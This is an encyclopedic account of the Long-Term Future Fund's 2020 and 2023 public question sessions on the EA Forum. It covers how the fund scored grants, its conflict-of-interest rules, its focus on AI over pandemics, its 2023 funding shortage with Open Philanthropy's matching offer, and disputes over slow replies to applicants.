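# The Long-Term Future Fund's Ask Us Anything sessions of 2020 and 2023

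## The fund before 2020 and its record on conflicts of interest

The Long-Term Future Fund made grants for work on catastrophic risks, especially those from advanced artificial intelligence. It was one of several funds under EA Funds, which collected donations from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. EA Funds was at first part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that legally made the grants. A small committee of fund managers, volunteers with other jobs, read the applications and voted on them. In December 2020 and September 2023, the managers opened threads on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, and answered questions from anyone. People asked how the managers chose grants, what they did when they knew the applicant, how much more money they could use and why so much of it went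 to AI.

The fund was based on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Its managers looked for projects that might lower the chance of a global catastrophe or spread longtermist ideas. Individual donors funded it through the EA Funds website and left the choice of projects to the committee. A manager reported in the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) question session that the fund had given out about $1.5 million a year over the previous two years, or roughly $500,000 per grant round.

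That was little money in a field where Open Philanthropy, the largest longtermist funder of the period, was already active. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager who also ran the discussion site LessWrong, explained in the same session why a small fund was still useful. Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants below about $300,000. Many private donors avoided giving to individuals and new groups, partly because such gifts are often not tax-deductible, and CEA had the legal structure to get around that. So the fund supported people changing careers, independent researchers and projects too new to have a track record. All but one of its grants in November 2020 went to individuals. Habryka thought that without Open Philanthropy and another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, much more of the fund's money would have gone to established organisations.

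The managers accepted that grants like these often come to nothing. They called their approach hits-based giving, which means funding projects that are likely to fail because a few large successes may make up for the rest. One manager argued that employers are right to be wary of unproven hires, since firing people damages morale, and that a funder can take the risk instead by paying for a period of independent work. Donors had few ways to judge whether such bets were sensible. They relied mainly on the payout reports, the fund's public accounts of its grant rounds. The manager most excited about a grant usually wrote the reasons for it, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report.

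An earlier team had held a public question session on 20 December 2018, soon after making its first grants. One commenter pointed out that the fund had made no grants between March 2017 and July 2018. A manager rejected using a scoring rubric to select grants and compared the work to a venture capitalist's. Competence and track record counted, but the manager would recommend a grant only if their own understanding of the world implied that the plan would work. They conceded that this made it harder for applicants to predict their chances, but thought it worthwhile because applicants would have no fixed measure to game. The manager made two exceptions, for people with a good record who needed financial slack and for rewarding work already done. A manager also said that the team was open to funding work on risks other than AI and expected to fund some, though AI worried that manager most. At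 that point the managers still expected half or more of the money to go to larger organisations.

### The April 2019 round

The April 2019 round, a few months later, shaped the fund's reputation. A donation of about $715,000 arrived unexpectedly after applications had closed, and the managers reopened applications for two weeks. The fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) recommended $923,150 in grants, subject to checks by CEA. Its official payout report, *April 2019* (2019), lists a final total of $875,150 for 21 recipients.

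Habryka wrote many of the explanations and tried to give the reasons that had actually persuaded him, even when he had arguments that were easier to defend in public. One grant paid for copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel meant to teach scientific thinking, as prizes for about 650 participants in two mathematics olympiads. He argued that these students were able, young and not yet committed to a career, so a good book might change what they did with their lives. He admitted that he did not know the applicant and had no strong endorsement of the team. He wrote that he felt least confident about another grant, to someone retraining in AI safety, and that with slightly more time he would have talked to the applicant. He doubted that the doctoral student Alex Turner's line of research would get far, but backed him because he admired how Turner worked and because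 researchers he trusted thought more highly of the topic.

Other grants in the round relied on personal acquaintance. A fund manager recommended three independent researchers partly because the manager had learned a lot about AI safety from talking with each of them. One of the three had co-founded a software company with the manager, which the write-up mentioned in passing. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, were to assess the quality of the work afterwards.

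The forum post drew many critical comments, which Habryka answered at length. One reader protested that he was having to defend 14 detailed write-ups against quibbles and some rudeness, and that this would teach funders to publish less. The grants still came up in the Long-Term Future Fund session in December 2020. One commenter recalled finding them suspicious at the time, but now thought well of quite a few that they would once have ranked among the worst. Another hesitated to recommend the fund to friends outside the movement, since a number of its grants would look weird to anyone moderately sceptical. Jonas Vollmer, who by then headed EA Funds, thought some of the April 2019 grants had not been good and some of the criticism had been correct. He would not name the grants, for fear of harming the recipients.

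### Conflicts of interest

Some of the distrust was about managers' ties to applicants. A conflict of interest is a personal, financial or professional tie that could bias a manager's judgement of an applicant. The fund was almost certain to run into such conflicts because its managers worked in the same small field as the applicants. EA Funds also wanted managers with wide networks. When it announced new appointments, it said it had recruited privately partly because it believed well-connected managers do substantially better (EA Funds, 2021).

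At first the managers had only an informal routine. A manager with a tie to an applicant left a note in the voting spreadsheet, and the others decided whether that manager should withdraw. If the two had worked together, the team usually just mentioned it in the payout report. If they shared a house, the team sought outside opinions. Any manager could also veto a grant.

In February 2020 the team posted a written conflict-of-interest policy for comment. *Request for Feedback* (Habryka, 2020) presented it as a first draft that was stricter than CEA's general rules. The policy relied mainly on disclosure and reserved recusal, a manager's withdrawal from the decision, for the closest ties.

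| Tie between manager and applicant | Enough for recusal? | Made public if the manager voted and the grant went ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic or sexual relationship, current or ended less than a year ago | Yes | Not applicable: recusals generally stayed private |
| Close family | Yes | Not applicable, as above |
| Substantial relationship that ended more than a year ago, or a current partner's other partner | No | Yes |
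| Shared home | No | Yes |
| Manager's partner or very close friend depends on the applicant for work or money | No | Yes |
| Close friendship (about four hours a month together), or a joint project worth $10,000 or 50 hours | No | Disclosure required, audience not specified |
| Ordinary friendship | No | No |

The draft then listed softer warning signs, including a feud, a large favour owed, a rival project and an intense retreat attended together. A commenter named Larks noticed that it did not cover managers employed by the applicant. Habryka pointed to CEA's general policy, which was also unfinished. That policy barred managers from proposing grants to their own organisation, arguing for them or taking part in the decision, except to oppose them. Managers could still give neutral information when colleagues asked.

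To illustrate how the draft would have worked, suppose Ana, a fund manager, shares a flat with Ben, who applies for $30,000 to do AI research. Ana is the only manager who knows his subfield. She would have to tell her colleagues about the flat, but she could vote. By the practice Habryka described, the others would collect more references than usual and still give her vote some weight. If the grant were approved, the payout report would mention the shared flat. Ben would see the text first and could ask the managers to vote again without Ana, which would make the statement unnecessary. If the two had also been a couple until eight months ago, that would be reason enough for Ana to step aside, and if she did, donors would probably never hear of it. If they had separated fourteen months ago, she could vote, and the public would learn of the old relationship.

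Several commenters found this too lax. Will Bradshaw thought that close friendship or active collaboration should require recusal. Larks added that the fund's donors, like shareholders in a listed company, depended on public information in a way that Open Philanthropy's few very rich donors did not. Others objected instead that publishing past romantic relationships invaded people's privacy and might deter them from applying. To address both complaints, Hamish Hobbs proposed a system modelled on the Australian public service, in which managers would report every tie to a third party, who would decide in confidence how to handle it. Habryka worried that the third party would have even less time than the managers.

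His main argument was that, for most grants, only one or two managers understood the project well enough to judge it, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. The full committee could spare no more than about an hour per grant. If the informed manager withdrew, the rest would either take that person's word, which would make recusal a formality, or turn down some of the best applications. Vollmer disagreed in May 2020, writing that the other managers could still vote and the recused one could still tell them what they needed to know. Habryka replied that in his experience this did not happen, because people who recused themselves stopped making the case for the grant, and the grant then tended to fail. Neither of them had figures to show whether a part-time committee could get the information it needed from a recused colleague.

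Vollmer's view prevailed once he took charge of EA Funds later that year. The Long-Term Future Fund's payout report of September 2020 announced to donors that stricter rules on grants to managers' personal acquaintances were coming. It also disclosed that Adam Gleave had recused himself from a $75,000 grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where he was a graduate student, and Asya Bergal from a $75,000 grant to AI Impacts, where she was a contractor.

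In the December session, someone asked what the fund's biggest mistake was, and Vollmer's answers included conflicts of interest. Donors had suspected conflicts behind some 2019 grants, but he said that either there were none or the managers had handled them properly. He could recall one case that they might not have handled well. He gave no details, so outsiders had only his word for this. His remedy was to keep making grants that involved conflicts, with safeguards to stop the conflicts from affecting decisions. Elsewhere in the thread, a fund manager said they voted on the fund's money much as they would spend their own, but were far more cautious about conflicts when it was donors' money. The fund did not yet review past grants systematically, but another answer suggested that any detailed review could start with disputed grants and those with possible conflicts.

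Vollmer also said he hoped to publish an updated policy. In spring 2021, a reader of the appointments announcement asked whether the policy was public, and the answer was "not yet". When asked again later, Vollmer pasted the internal working text into the EA Funds comment thread, called it a beta version and said a polished one would take a while.

Those rules reversed the 2020 draft. Ana would now tell the fund's chair that she had a conflict, without having to say what kind. By default she would leave the discussion and the vote. She would also lose access to the evaluation document so that her colleagues could write freely, but they could still consult her as they would any referee. If nobody else could judge Ben's work, the chair and the head of EA Funds would try to pass the application to another good grantmaker. They might let a conflicted evaluation go ahead only if that proved difficult,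 after careful discussion and perhaps with extra precautions. The payout report would not have to mention any of this. The new rules addressed most of Bradshaw's complaint and the worries about privacy, but not Larks's concern, because a donor reading the report could no longer tell which grants had gone to a manager's friends.

The reports had meanwhile become less detailed. For the November 2019 round, Habryka (2020), in *Long-Term Future Fund*, gave only short explanations because the team had run out of time. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) report, he apologised for giving less detail than before and said he was cutting back his work for the fund because he had grown less excited about what it could achieve. When EA Funds asked donors that year how likely they were to recommend the fund to a friend, they gave an average score of 6.5 out of 10, although some of the low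 marks came from satisfied donors whose friends had no interest in longtermism. In its September 2020 payout report, the fund promised to be more open about how it made grants. Within the next few months it would publish a description of its process, and its new team would take questions from the public on the EA Forum.

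## The December 2020 session

The session ran from Friday 4 to Monday 7 December 2020. The committee then had five managers: Matt Wage, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal. Gleave and Bergal, who had joined that year, answered many of the questions, as did Habryka and Vollmer. The managers had just finished a grant round that, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) report, drew three times as many applications as the previous round and twice as many good ones. The managers attributed most of the rise to better outreach, particularly through the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity.

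### How the managers decided

Gleave explained that each manager scored an application from −5 to +5, with 0 for a project that would have no impact. The fund averaged the scores and made the grant if the average was at least 2.5. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, a later post by the fund, gives the threshold's past range as 2.0 to 2.5 and its level by then as 2.9. Vollmer thought averaging was close to ideal because a grant could go through if one manager was very excited about it and the others were not much against it.

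Suppose a researcher asks for $40,000 to write a textbook on AI safety. Two managers admire her earlier work and give 5. The other three see little in the plan and give 1. The average is 2.6, so she gets the money, although most of the committee scored her well below the threshold. Suppose someone else wants to give talks about AI risk in secondary schools. Four managers give 4. The fifth fears that clumsy talks would turn parents against anyone who tried again later, and gives −4. The average is 2.4, so the application fails. If the fifth manager had thought the talks merely useless and given 0, the average would have been 3.2.

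Because scores were averaged, a strong opponent had more influence than a strong supporter. A score of 5 is only 2.5 points above the threshold, while a score of −5 is 7.5 points below it, so one −5 cancels out three 5s. Averaging therefore helped projects that some managers strongly supported and others were indifferent to, but not projects that one manager thought dangerous. Gleave was unsure whether the fund should look for more consensus or back anything that excited at least one manager. He suggested checking how grants that had divided the committee turned out.

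Vollmer put the acceptance rate at roughly 15 to 30%, excluding obvious rejections. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023) later reported 211 applications and 34 grants for the whole of 2020, or about one in six. The rate excluding obvious rejections must have been somewhat higher.

Bergal most often turned down plausible applications because the project would not matter enough for the long-term future, even if it went well. Less often, she doubted that the applicant could carry it out. Her examples in the Long-Term Future Fund thread were a research question that seemed unimportant, a solution that did not address the real bottleneck, and a project that needed exceptional execution from someone with no track record or trusted referees. Habryka most often saw applications with no real connection to the fund's purpose, such as a request to support a local recycling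 charity. Vollmer recalled that the fund had even declined a professor with tens of thousands of citations because the work was only loosely related to its aims.

Bergal was more lenient with people moving into AI safety from other fields. She did not expect them to have done any AI safety work yet, and instead judged their earlier work by the standards of its own field. She reasoned that if a year's grant showed that someone had a talent for the subject, the fund had in a sense paid for a whole career of research.

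### Projects that might do harm

Ozzie Gooen, who worked on forecasting research, raised the question of downside risk, the chance that a project does harm rather than merely failing. One manager listed several kinds of project that worried them:

- work that speeds up a dangerous technology without speeding up safety work even more
- careless lobbying that makes policymakers less willing to listen in future
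- outreach that gives people a bad first impression of longtermists or attracts hostile press
- a weak team that takes on a coordinating role and keeps out a better one

The concern about weak teams troubled Gooen. He wrote that companies put together imperfect teams quickly and break them up if they fail, but people seemed to expect a new charity to last forever and so had to be very sure before starting one. Bergal replied that such cases were rare and that the shortage of projects with any real chance of success was a much bigger constraint. Vollmer worried that the list would put off good applicants. He encouraged people to try risky projects if they sought criticism and checked their plans with others in the field.

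Gleave estimated that fear of harm affected fewer than 10% of decisions, though the share was higher in community building, biosecurity and policy. In those areas he worried about the unilateralist's curse, meaning that if several funders can each back a harmful project alone, the one who most overrates it is likely to do so.

### Independent researchers or organisations

The managers disagreed about funding people who wanted to do independent research for years. Gleave thought it was hard to do great work alone, and wanted a strong case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Linda Linsefors, a commenter, objected that AI safety organisations had very few openings, so failing to get a job at one was weak evidence against a candidate. Bergal agreed, and gave this as one reason she was keen to fund independent work.

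Gleave accepted that competition was fierce, but he saw the fund's grants as a bridge to a job. He estimated that most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10 to 30% a year and still train new people properly. He guessed that at that rate they would outgrow the supply of new talent in three to seven years, and the fund would then give a smaller share of its grants to individuals. Linsefors was unconvinced and pointed out that the founders of those organisations had had no AI safety mentors themselves. Some other managers worried more than Gleave did about bad incentives in universities and company laboratories.

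Habryka doubted that a part-time committee could judge whether a new organisation deserved $1 million a year. Funding three groups at $500,000 each would also have used almost all of the fund's budget. Gleave was more hopeful about funding organisations and suggested separate teams for small and large grants.

In practice, Gleave's high bar allowed exceptions. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report includes his case for giving Adam Shimi $60,000 for a year of independent research. Shimi had a doctorate, received about an hour of informal mentoring a week from an established researcher, and was struggling to find a position during the pandemic.

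### Too cautious, or too hard to follow?

One prospective donor thought the fund took too few risks, especially on applicants the managers did not know well. Gleave considered it fairly close to risk-neutral, meaning that it judged gambles by their average result and did not mark them down for uncertainty. He received about twice as many complaints about too much risk as about too little. He also assumed from the start that most projects do nothing for the long-term future, since otherwise someone would already have dealt with the biggest dangers. He admitted that this assumption led to much the same decisions as caution would. He knew of no rejected project that had turned out really well, but he had not checked systematically, and he would have heard only about those that found money elsewhere.

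Linchuan Zhang, a commenter who later became a fund manager, suspected that the fund was too cautious for a different reason. He had read three of the 2020 payout reports and found only one grant that he disagreed with at all confidently. He thought that managers with private information and more time should make some grants that look wrong to an outsider, and that if they made none, they were probably choosing grants that were easy to defend. He favoured something like an Open Philanthropy rule that, as he understood it, left up to a tenth of grants to a grantmaker's discretion, even if the organisation's leaders were unconvinced.

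Habryka agreed with him, writing in the Long-Term Future Fund thread that pressure towards safer grants had greatly reduced the fund's expected value and was one reason he had become less involved. Gleave defended grants that outsiders could understand, arguing that they made it easier to hold the managers to account and that donors reasonably give less when they cannot tell how their money is being used. Zhang's evidence was suggestive at best because, as he acknowledged, he might have shared the managers' taste. Habryka's account is stronger evidence because he had sat on the committee through the change.

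Vollmer thought the fund might be slightly too cautious, and proposed a second fund for donors who wanted grants they could easily follow. The new fund would mostly support established longtermist institutes, leaving the existing fund free to rely on its managers' judgement. Neel Nanda, another commenter, liked the idea but pointed out that if donors gave $100,000 to an institute that Open Philanthropy already supported, Open Philanthropy could give it $100,000 less and spend the money elsewhere. The donors would believe they had helped the institute when they had added to Open Philanthropy's budget. Vollmer suggested telling donors this openly.

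### Checking the results

All grantees had to send CEA a report on how they had spent their grants. The managers reviewed past work closely when someone applied for a renewal, and informally reviewed grants that had been controversial or had gone especially well or badly. Gleave explained that many grants were too small to justify a full evaluation.

A commenter asked whether the managers forecast the results of grants to compare with what happened later. They did not make such forecasts. Habryka had tried forecasting at LessWrong, where it took him five to ten hours to write a useful set of questions, and he thought getting five argumentative people to agree on the wording would take longer. The commenter wondered why they had to agree, since each manager could forecast whichever questions they liked. Vollmer was more enthusiastic about forecasting and wanted quick forecasts for perhaps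 half the grants. He suggested asking whether a trusted outsider would rate a grant at least 7 out of 10 a year later, so that managers would not be judging their own grants.

Six months after the session, an outsider reviewed 23 of the fund's early grants, from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds (Sempere, 2021, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*). He briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each recipient and judged how the project had gone against what he would have expected.

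| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%. He found that disappointing at first, but thought it might be about right for a fund that practised hits-based giving. The largest share of the money, more than a third, went to projects he could find little about. He followed up on some of these and learned that a few recipients had produced work but had not published it, or had put it somewhere hard to find. Of the 17 grants he could judge, 11 (about 65%) had met or beaten expectations. His results are therefore only a rough guide to the fund's success, and are better evidence that outsiders could find out little about its grants.

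One clear success was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers or users intend. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere noted that nobody had measured whether the videos produced researchers or donors, which he considered the real test. He also found that grantees who had already done similar work tended to do better.

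Sempere kept most of his individual verdicts private to avoid hurting people who had taken a reasonable gamble, though he showed them to some of the managers. He also left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. The fund had given Sempere himself $41,337 for research in November 2020.

### AI and pandemics

Gleave thought the fund's biggest mistake was describing itself badly to donors, an answer that led to the longest criticism in the thread. Some donors were disappointed that the fund did not pay for work on climate change, and others were surprised by how many of its grants concerned AI. EA Funds had rewritten the fund's web page to make its focus clearer and had added a separate climate fund.

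An anonymous commenter found the new page almost as misleading. Its first sentence described grants on global catastrophic risks, "especially potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence and pandemics". Donors had to read about 1,500 words further to learn that grants had so far favoured AI and would probably continue to do so. In a quick count from a spreadsheet of past grants, the commenter found that work on AI had received more than half of all the money, and about 19 times as much as work on pandemics, which had received $114,000 in five grants. Even forecasting had received 2.5 times as much as pandemics, and training in rational thinking more than four times as much. The commenter estimated that Open Philanthropy spent only about $1.50 on AI for every dollar on biosecurity.

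A reply on the fund's behalf attributed the imbalance to a lack of applications. It added that applicants read the page too, and that fewer biosecurity researchers might apply if it stopped mentioning pandemics. The commenter answered that donors should come first, because they were giving money based on the description. The commenter also argued that waiting for applications was a poor way to find biosecurity projects, since few effective altruists worked in the field and its large institutes were unlikely to apply, and asked why almost all the managers had a background in AI if the two causes really were equal. The Long-Term Future Fund's September 2020 report gives part of the answer. The fund had deliberately looked for managers with AI expertise, partly because it expected more good applications in that area.

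Gleave thought both descriptions were accurate. The first sentence gave the fund's aims, and would be the more accurate one if, say, an outstanding new biosecurity organisation applied and took most of a round's money. The later sentence better described an ordinary round. He considered adding a breakdown of past grants by area, but worried it would soon be out of date. The commenter replied that a few sentences could cover both past grants and future hopes, and offered a draft. Vollmer agreed with many of the criticisms and said improvements were coming.

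The commenter had the better case, because a donor choosing a fund needs to know where the money usually goes, and one sentence near the top would have been enough. The explanation about applications was also incomplete. Elsewhere in the Long-Term Future Fund thread, Gleave said that the fund had received a reasonable number of biosecurity applications in recent rounds but had accepted relatively few, because many proposed only to raise general awareness. In its next set of grants, the fund gave $100,000 for an app to fight pandemics and $18,000 for a doctorate on modelling them, together more than the commenter's total for all earlier years. But it expected to recover up to the full $100,000 from another source, and AI still dominated the list.

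The managers gave few detailed reasons for favouring AI. The reply to the commenter cited arguments that Open Philanthropy and others had already published, and the committee's own expertise. Gleave had not thought especially deeply about how to rank the causes, because the ranking rarely affected a decision. He saw applications' scores vary more within a cause area than between areas. He was about as excited by extra work on biosecurity as on AI, but saw no promising opportunity in climate change, which already attracted plenty of money.

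Bergal was more specific about what would change her mind. She would be unlikely to fund alignment research if she believed that AI systems would get better at learning human preferences exactly as fast as they became more capable. She would be unlikely to fund any work on AI risk if she thought institutions already had strong enough incentives to take every precaution before building a dangerous system. If she became certain that very advanced AI was coming soon in the form of large neural networks, she would probably stop funding speculative research on other designs. She doubted that most research on these questions would produce strong enough evidence to change her decisions.

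### How much more the fund could spend

The fund had about $315,000 in hand in December 2020, roughly a fifth of the $1.5 million it usually spent in a year. Asked about its room for more funding, meaning how much more it could spend without lowering its standards, one manager gave a median guess of $2 million over the next year. The fund made three rounds of grants a year, and if the recent rise in good applications lasted, each round could use $600,000 to $700,000 instead of the usual $500,000. The manager estimated that donations would have to rise by about $400,000 from their 2020 level to cover a full year at that rate. Two other managers offered figures. One also said $2 million, and the other thought slightly more than $1.5 million was likelier.

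Vollmer suggested $15 million a year by 2025 as a plausible goal, provided the grants stayed about as good as they were. He thought the main obstacle was the managers' limited time, so he planned to recruit more of them and was considering a full-time specialist. He had not yet discussed these ideas with the committee, and he was not sure that EA Funds should concentrate on grantmaking, since other funders were expanding. Another answer in the Long-Term Future Fund thread implied a much lower ceiling. Asked how they would spend $1 billion, one manager guessed that more grants of the fund's usual kind could absorb about another $40 million over a decade.

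The estimate of $2 million was soon out of date. By the following spring, the fund had made 27 more grants totaling $1.65 million, more than it had spent in all of 2020. In its May 2021 report, the managers expected to be able to spend $3 million to $8 million that year. They did not yet have the money, and had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $1 million to $1.5 million of it.

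## Money and delays in the September 2023 session

By 2023 the fund was giving out about seven times as much money as in 2020. Asya Bergal, its chair since February 2021, gave the figures in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, which she published that August as she prepared to step down. In the year to March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. Her biggest change as chair was to accept applications all year instead of in three rounds, an idea she credited to Ozzie Gooen. She thought this brought in good projects that no other funder was open to. It also brought in more work, as applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023, according to *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

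The second session opened on 30 August 2023, and the managers answered most of the questions between 4 and 8 September. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, Linch, calebp and colleagues (2023) put the fund's 2022 total at about 250 grants worth about $10 million and asked readers to donate. "Linch" and "calebp" are the forum names of Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh. Zhang, who had questioned the managers in 2020, now led the answers. Parikh ran EA Funds and had long been its only full-time employee. Only Bergal and Oliver Habryka answered questions in both sessions. The other answers came from Daniel Eth, Lauro Langosco and Lawrence Chan, part-time managers who worked on AI safety or AI governance.

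### The shortage and the matching offer

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, which had begun making large grants to longtermist projects earlier that year, shut down. More people applied to the Long-Term Future Fund as a result, and its managers raised the funding bar. Judging by the scores of the grants they had made earlier in 2022, the new bar would have ruled out 28% of them.

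This did not save enough money. The fund spent about $1 million a month from March to May 2023, and by 3 July it had $992,871 left. The managers therefore put roughly the bottom 40% of grants above the new bar on hold. Bergal and colleagues expected to make several of the postponed grants once they had raised more money.

Donations were only about $120,000 a month. In *EA Funds organisational update*, calebp (2023) attributed part of the decline in donations to falling technology shares and cryptocurrencies, and admitted spending relatively little time on donors. In the comments, Parikh estimated that EA Funds put about 100 times as much effort into evaluating grants as into raising money.

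Open Philanthropy, which had provided about 40% of the fund's money in 2022, was also changing its support. It wanted the fund to depend on it less, and replaced its fixed grants with a temporary matching offer. The terms were:

- Open Philanthropy would add $2 for every $1 that the public gave.
- It would pay at most $3.5 million, which covered the first $1.75 million of donations.
- The offer would last six months from 2 August 2023.
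- It excluded funders who gave more than $5 million a year to the Long-Term Future Fund and its sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, combined, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field.
- The fund had to keep operating broadly as before.

Parikh first estimated that an extra $1.27 million in donations would let the fund keep spending $1 million a month. Linch and calebp (2023) corrected this estimate on 29 August in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*. It was too low because it assumed almost $4 million in matching. The fund wanted $6 million for six months of grants and $200,000 for running costs. If Open Philanthropy gave the full $3.5 million, donors would have to give the other $2.7 million, about $2 million more than the managers expected to receive without an appeal.

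The match was worth less to donors than it might seem. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy wrote that the money would otherwise probably go to its other longtermist grants, and that the offer was not necessarily a strong endorsement of the fund. Zhang calculated the effect for a donor whose $1 moved $2 from those grants to the fund. The match would raise the value of the donation from $1 to $1.20 if the other grants did 90% as much good per dollar as the fund, and to $2.80 if they did 10% as much.

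To show what donations would buy, EA Funds published invented grants based on real applications. Each level in the table includes everything above it.

| Money for six months | Examples of what the fund could add |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | Four months' support for a vital senior contractor at a leading AI safety institution ($40,000); three weeks' work by an expert with a biosecurity team ($4,000) |
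| $1 million | A year of research on the inner workings of AI models by someone with a doctorate in machine learning ($120,000); four months for a physics student to move into AI safety ($7,500) |
| $5 million | Nine months of research with a senior researcher for a gifted recent graduate ($75,000); a Spanish translation of a blog series on AI and the future ($15,000) |
| $7.5 million | A year in a new area of AI safety for a researcher whose earlier grant had produced no substantial results ($85,000) |
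| $10 million | A trip to present an alignment paper that the managers did not think particularly useful ($2,000) |

The funding bar in August was between the $1 million and $5 million levels. Parikh had ranked six months of applications by score and added up their costs. But the managers scored applications carefully only when they were close to the bar, so the examples represent borderline grants better than the very best ones.

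Habryka thought the next $1.3 million of grants were among the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker. With matching, funding them would take about $430,000 in donations. Many of the grants were for people who had just finished SERI MATS, a training programme in alignment research, and wanted to continue their projects. He was unsure whether the fund could make good use of more than about $2 million, and had reservations about its future.

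The managers wanted the money quickly. Parikh's gut feeling was that $100 now was worth as much to the fund as $140 in three months. Tyler Maule, a commenter, found this implausible. He said many grants paid a stipend over 6 to 12 months, so the fund could pay half now and the rest when larger donors came forward. Eth replied that extra money would go to more people, not to larger grants, and that delaying payments would cause many problems, which he did not list. Maule's proposal would also have let the fund support more people at once, so only the second of Eth's points was an objection to it.

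By 13 September, donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million. Matching raised this to $3.3 million, enough to spend about $550,000 a month. Zhang no longer considered the fund severely short of money, though it could still use more. By 21 December, donors had used up the whole match. Spending stayed well below the target of $1 million a month. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports $6.29 million in recommended grants over eleven months, or about $570,000 a month. The fund accepted 19.3% of applications in that period, down from 37.4% in the previous sixteen months.

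### Why Open Philanthropy did not fund the projects itself

An anonymous commenter asked why Open Philanthropy did not pay for the unfunded projects if they were so good. The commenter reasoned that Open Philanthropy almost certainly knew about them, since Bergal worked there.

Habryka disagreed with many of Open Philanthropy's decisions and expected some differences, but his main explanation was a lack of staff. He guessed that its longtermist community-building team made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff, while the fund made about 250 with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff. If the fund's applicants all went to Open Philanthropy, he thought most would wait many months or be told to try the fund. His first figures for Open Philanthropy were much lower, and he raised them after Zhang objected. Zhang also pointed out that Open Philanthropy's grants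 were perhaps 10 to 20 times as large, which makes it less useful to compare grants per employee.

Bergal, speaking for herself, estimated that only around 10% of the fund's higher-rated applicants also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. She guessed that Habryka's best opportunities were mostly in AI safety research. Open Philanthropy had no open application process for that research and had one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants. She therefore warned against concluding that a project was poor value because Open Philanthropy had not funded it.

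Parikh said that having a chair who worked at Open Philanthropy had helped less than people might expect. Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to evaluating applications that the fund liked but could not afford. He was working on a way to share these applications so that Open Philanthropy's staff could look at some without being obliged to assess them all.

These answers explain why Open Philanthropy did not take over hundreds of small applications, but not why it did not give the fund more money, which would have needed little extra staff time. The reason was the plan to make the fund more independent, and some good projects had to wait while the managers looked for other donors.

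### The dispute over delays

Nuño Sempere, who had reviewed the fund's early grants in 2021, asked how long applicants waited. Zhang replied that the median was about a month and the mean about two months, and called this "obviously very bad". In August, Bergal had put the median at 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023 and the mean at 54 days over all time.

The median and mean differ because a small number of applicants waited a very long time. If five people wait 10, 20, 29, 40 and 171 days, the median (the middle value) is 29 days, but the longest wait raises the mean to 54. If that last person had waited a year, the median would still be 29 and the mean would be about 93. Bergal's two figures are hard to compare exactly because they cover different periods. If they described the same applications, the slower half of applicants would have waited at least 79 days on average. Another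 commenter, Esben Kran, asked for the full distribution and for the times of accepted applications, but nobody answered him in the session.

The fund still promised on its website to reply within eight weeks, and typically within four. Ryan Carey, a commenter, thought the fund was malfunctioning severely. He reasoned that the mean response time presumably included many easy decisions, so harder cases must have taken longer. He noted that the website warned applicants the fund might miss their deadlines, but didn't mention that replies might take more than eight weeks. He had also heard that applicants sometimes had to send several emails after the eight weeks had passed, then wait weeks more to learn what was happening. He accepted that the managers were trying hard and that the field needed an alternative to Open Philanthropy. But if the fund could not "get it together on a basic level",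 he thought donors should look for that alternative elsewhere.

Zhang called this "very fair", apologised for the website and said he would try to fix it. He told donors who cared about speed that they might prefer Manifund, a newer funder that he believed was faster. He said people had talked about replacing the fund ever since he joined in early 2022. He had become more pessimistic about anyone doing so, which was one reason he now worked at the fund almost full-time.

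Parikh disagreed with Carey. He had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Longview, and did not see how Carey could know that this fund was slower than average. The fund's mostly part-time staff had evaluated more than 1,000 applications in sixteen months and recommended over 300 grants. Parikh agreed, though, that the fund should be faster and give applicants more accurate expectations.

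Abraham Rowe, who had long experience raising money for charities, supported Parikh. He guessed that two months was faster than 80% of foundations and one month faster than 95%, and that traditional funders took three to six months on average. He was estimating from experience, but had no evident reason to flatter the fund. Carey replied that the fund was missing a standard it had set for itself. Being faster than other funders does not resolve this, because an applicant who relies on an eight-week promise may turn down a job or let a lease run out.

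Habryka also thought the criticism unfair. The fund's grant volume had grown about fivefold in the past one to two years, especially in the last eight months, and he thought the fund would have handled the basics well without that growth. Carey accepted that a temporary fivefold rise could cause serious trouble. A commenter called Rebecca disagreed, because she took "temporary" to mean a couple of months. She thought that after eight months to two years the managers should have adapted their systems, for example with automatic deadline reminders. She also doubted that demand would fall again, given the growing interest in AI safety.

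The application numbers support Rebecca's view. Applications rose about 2.6-fold between late 2021 and early 2023, and the increase is fivefold only when measured from 2020. The managers had time to anticipate the growth, and they had encouraged it by accepting applications all year.

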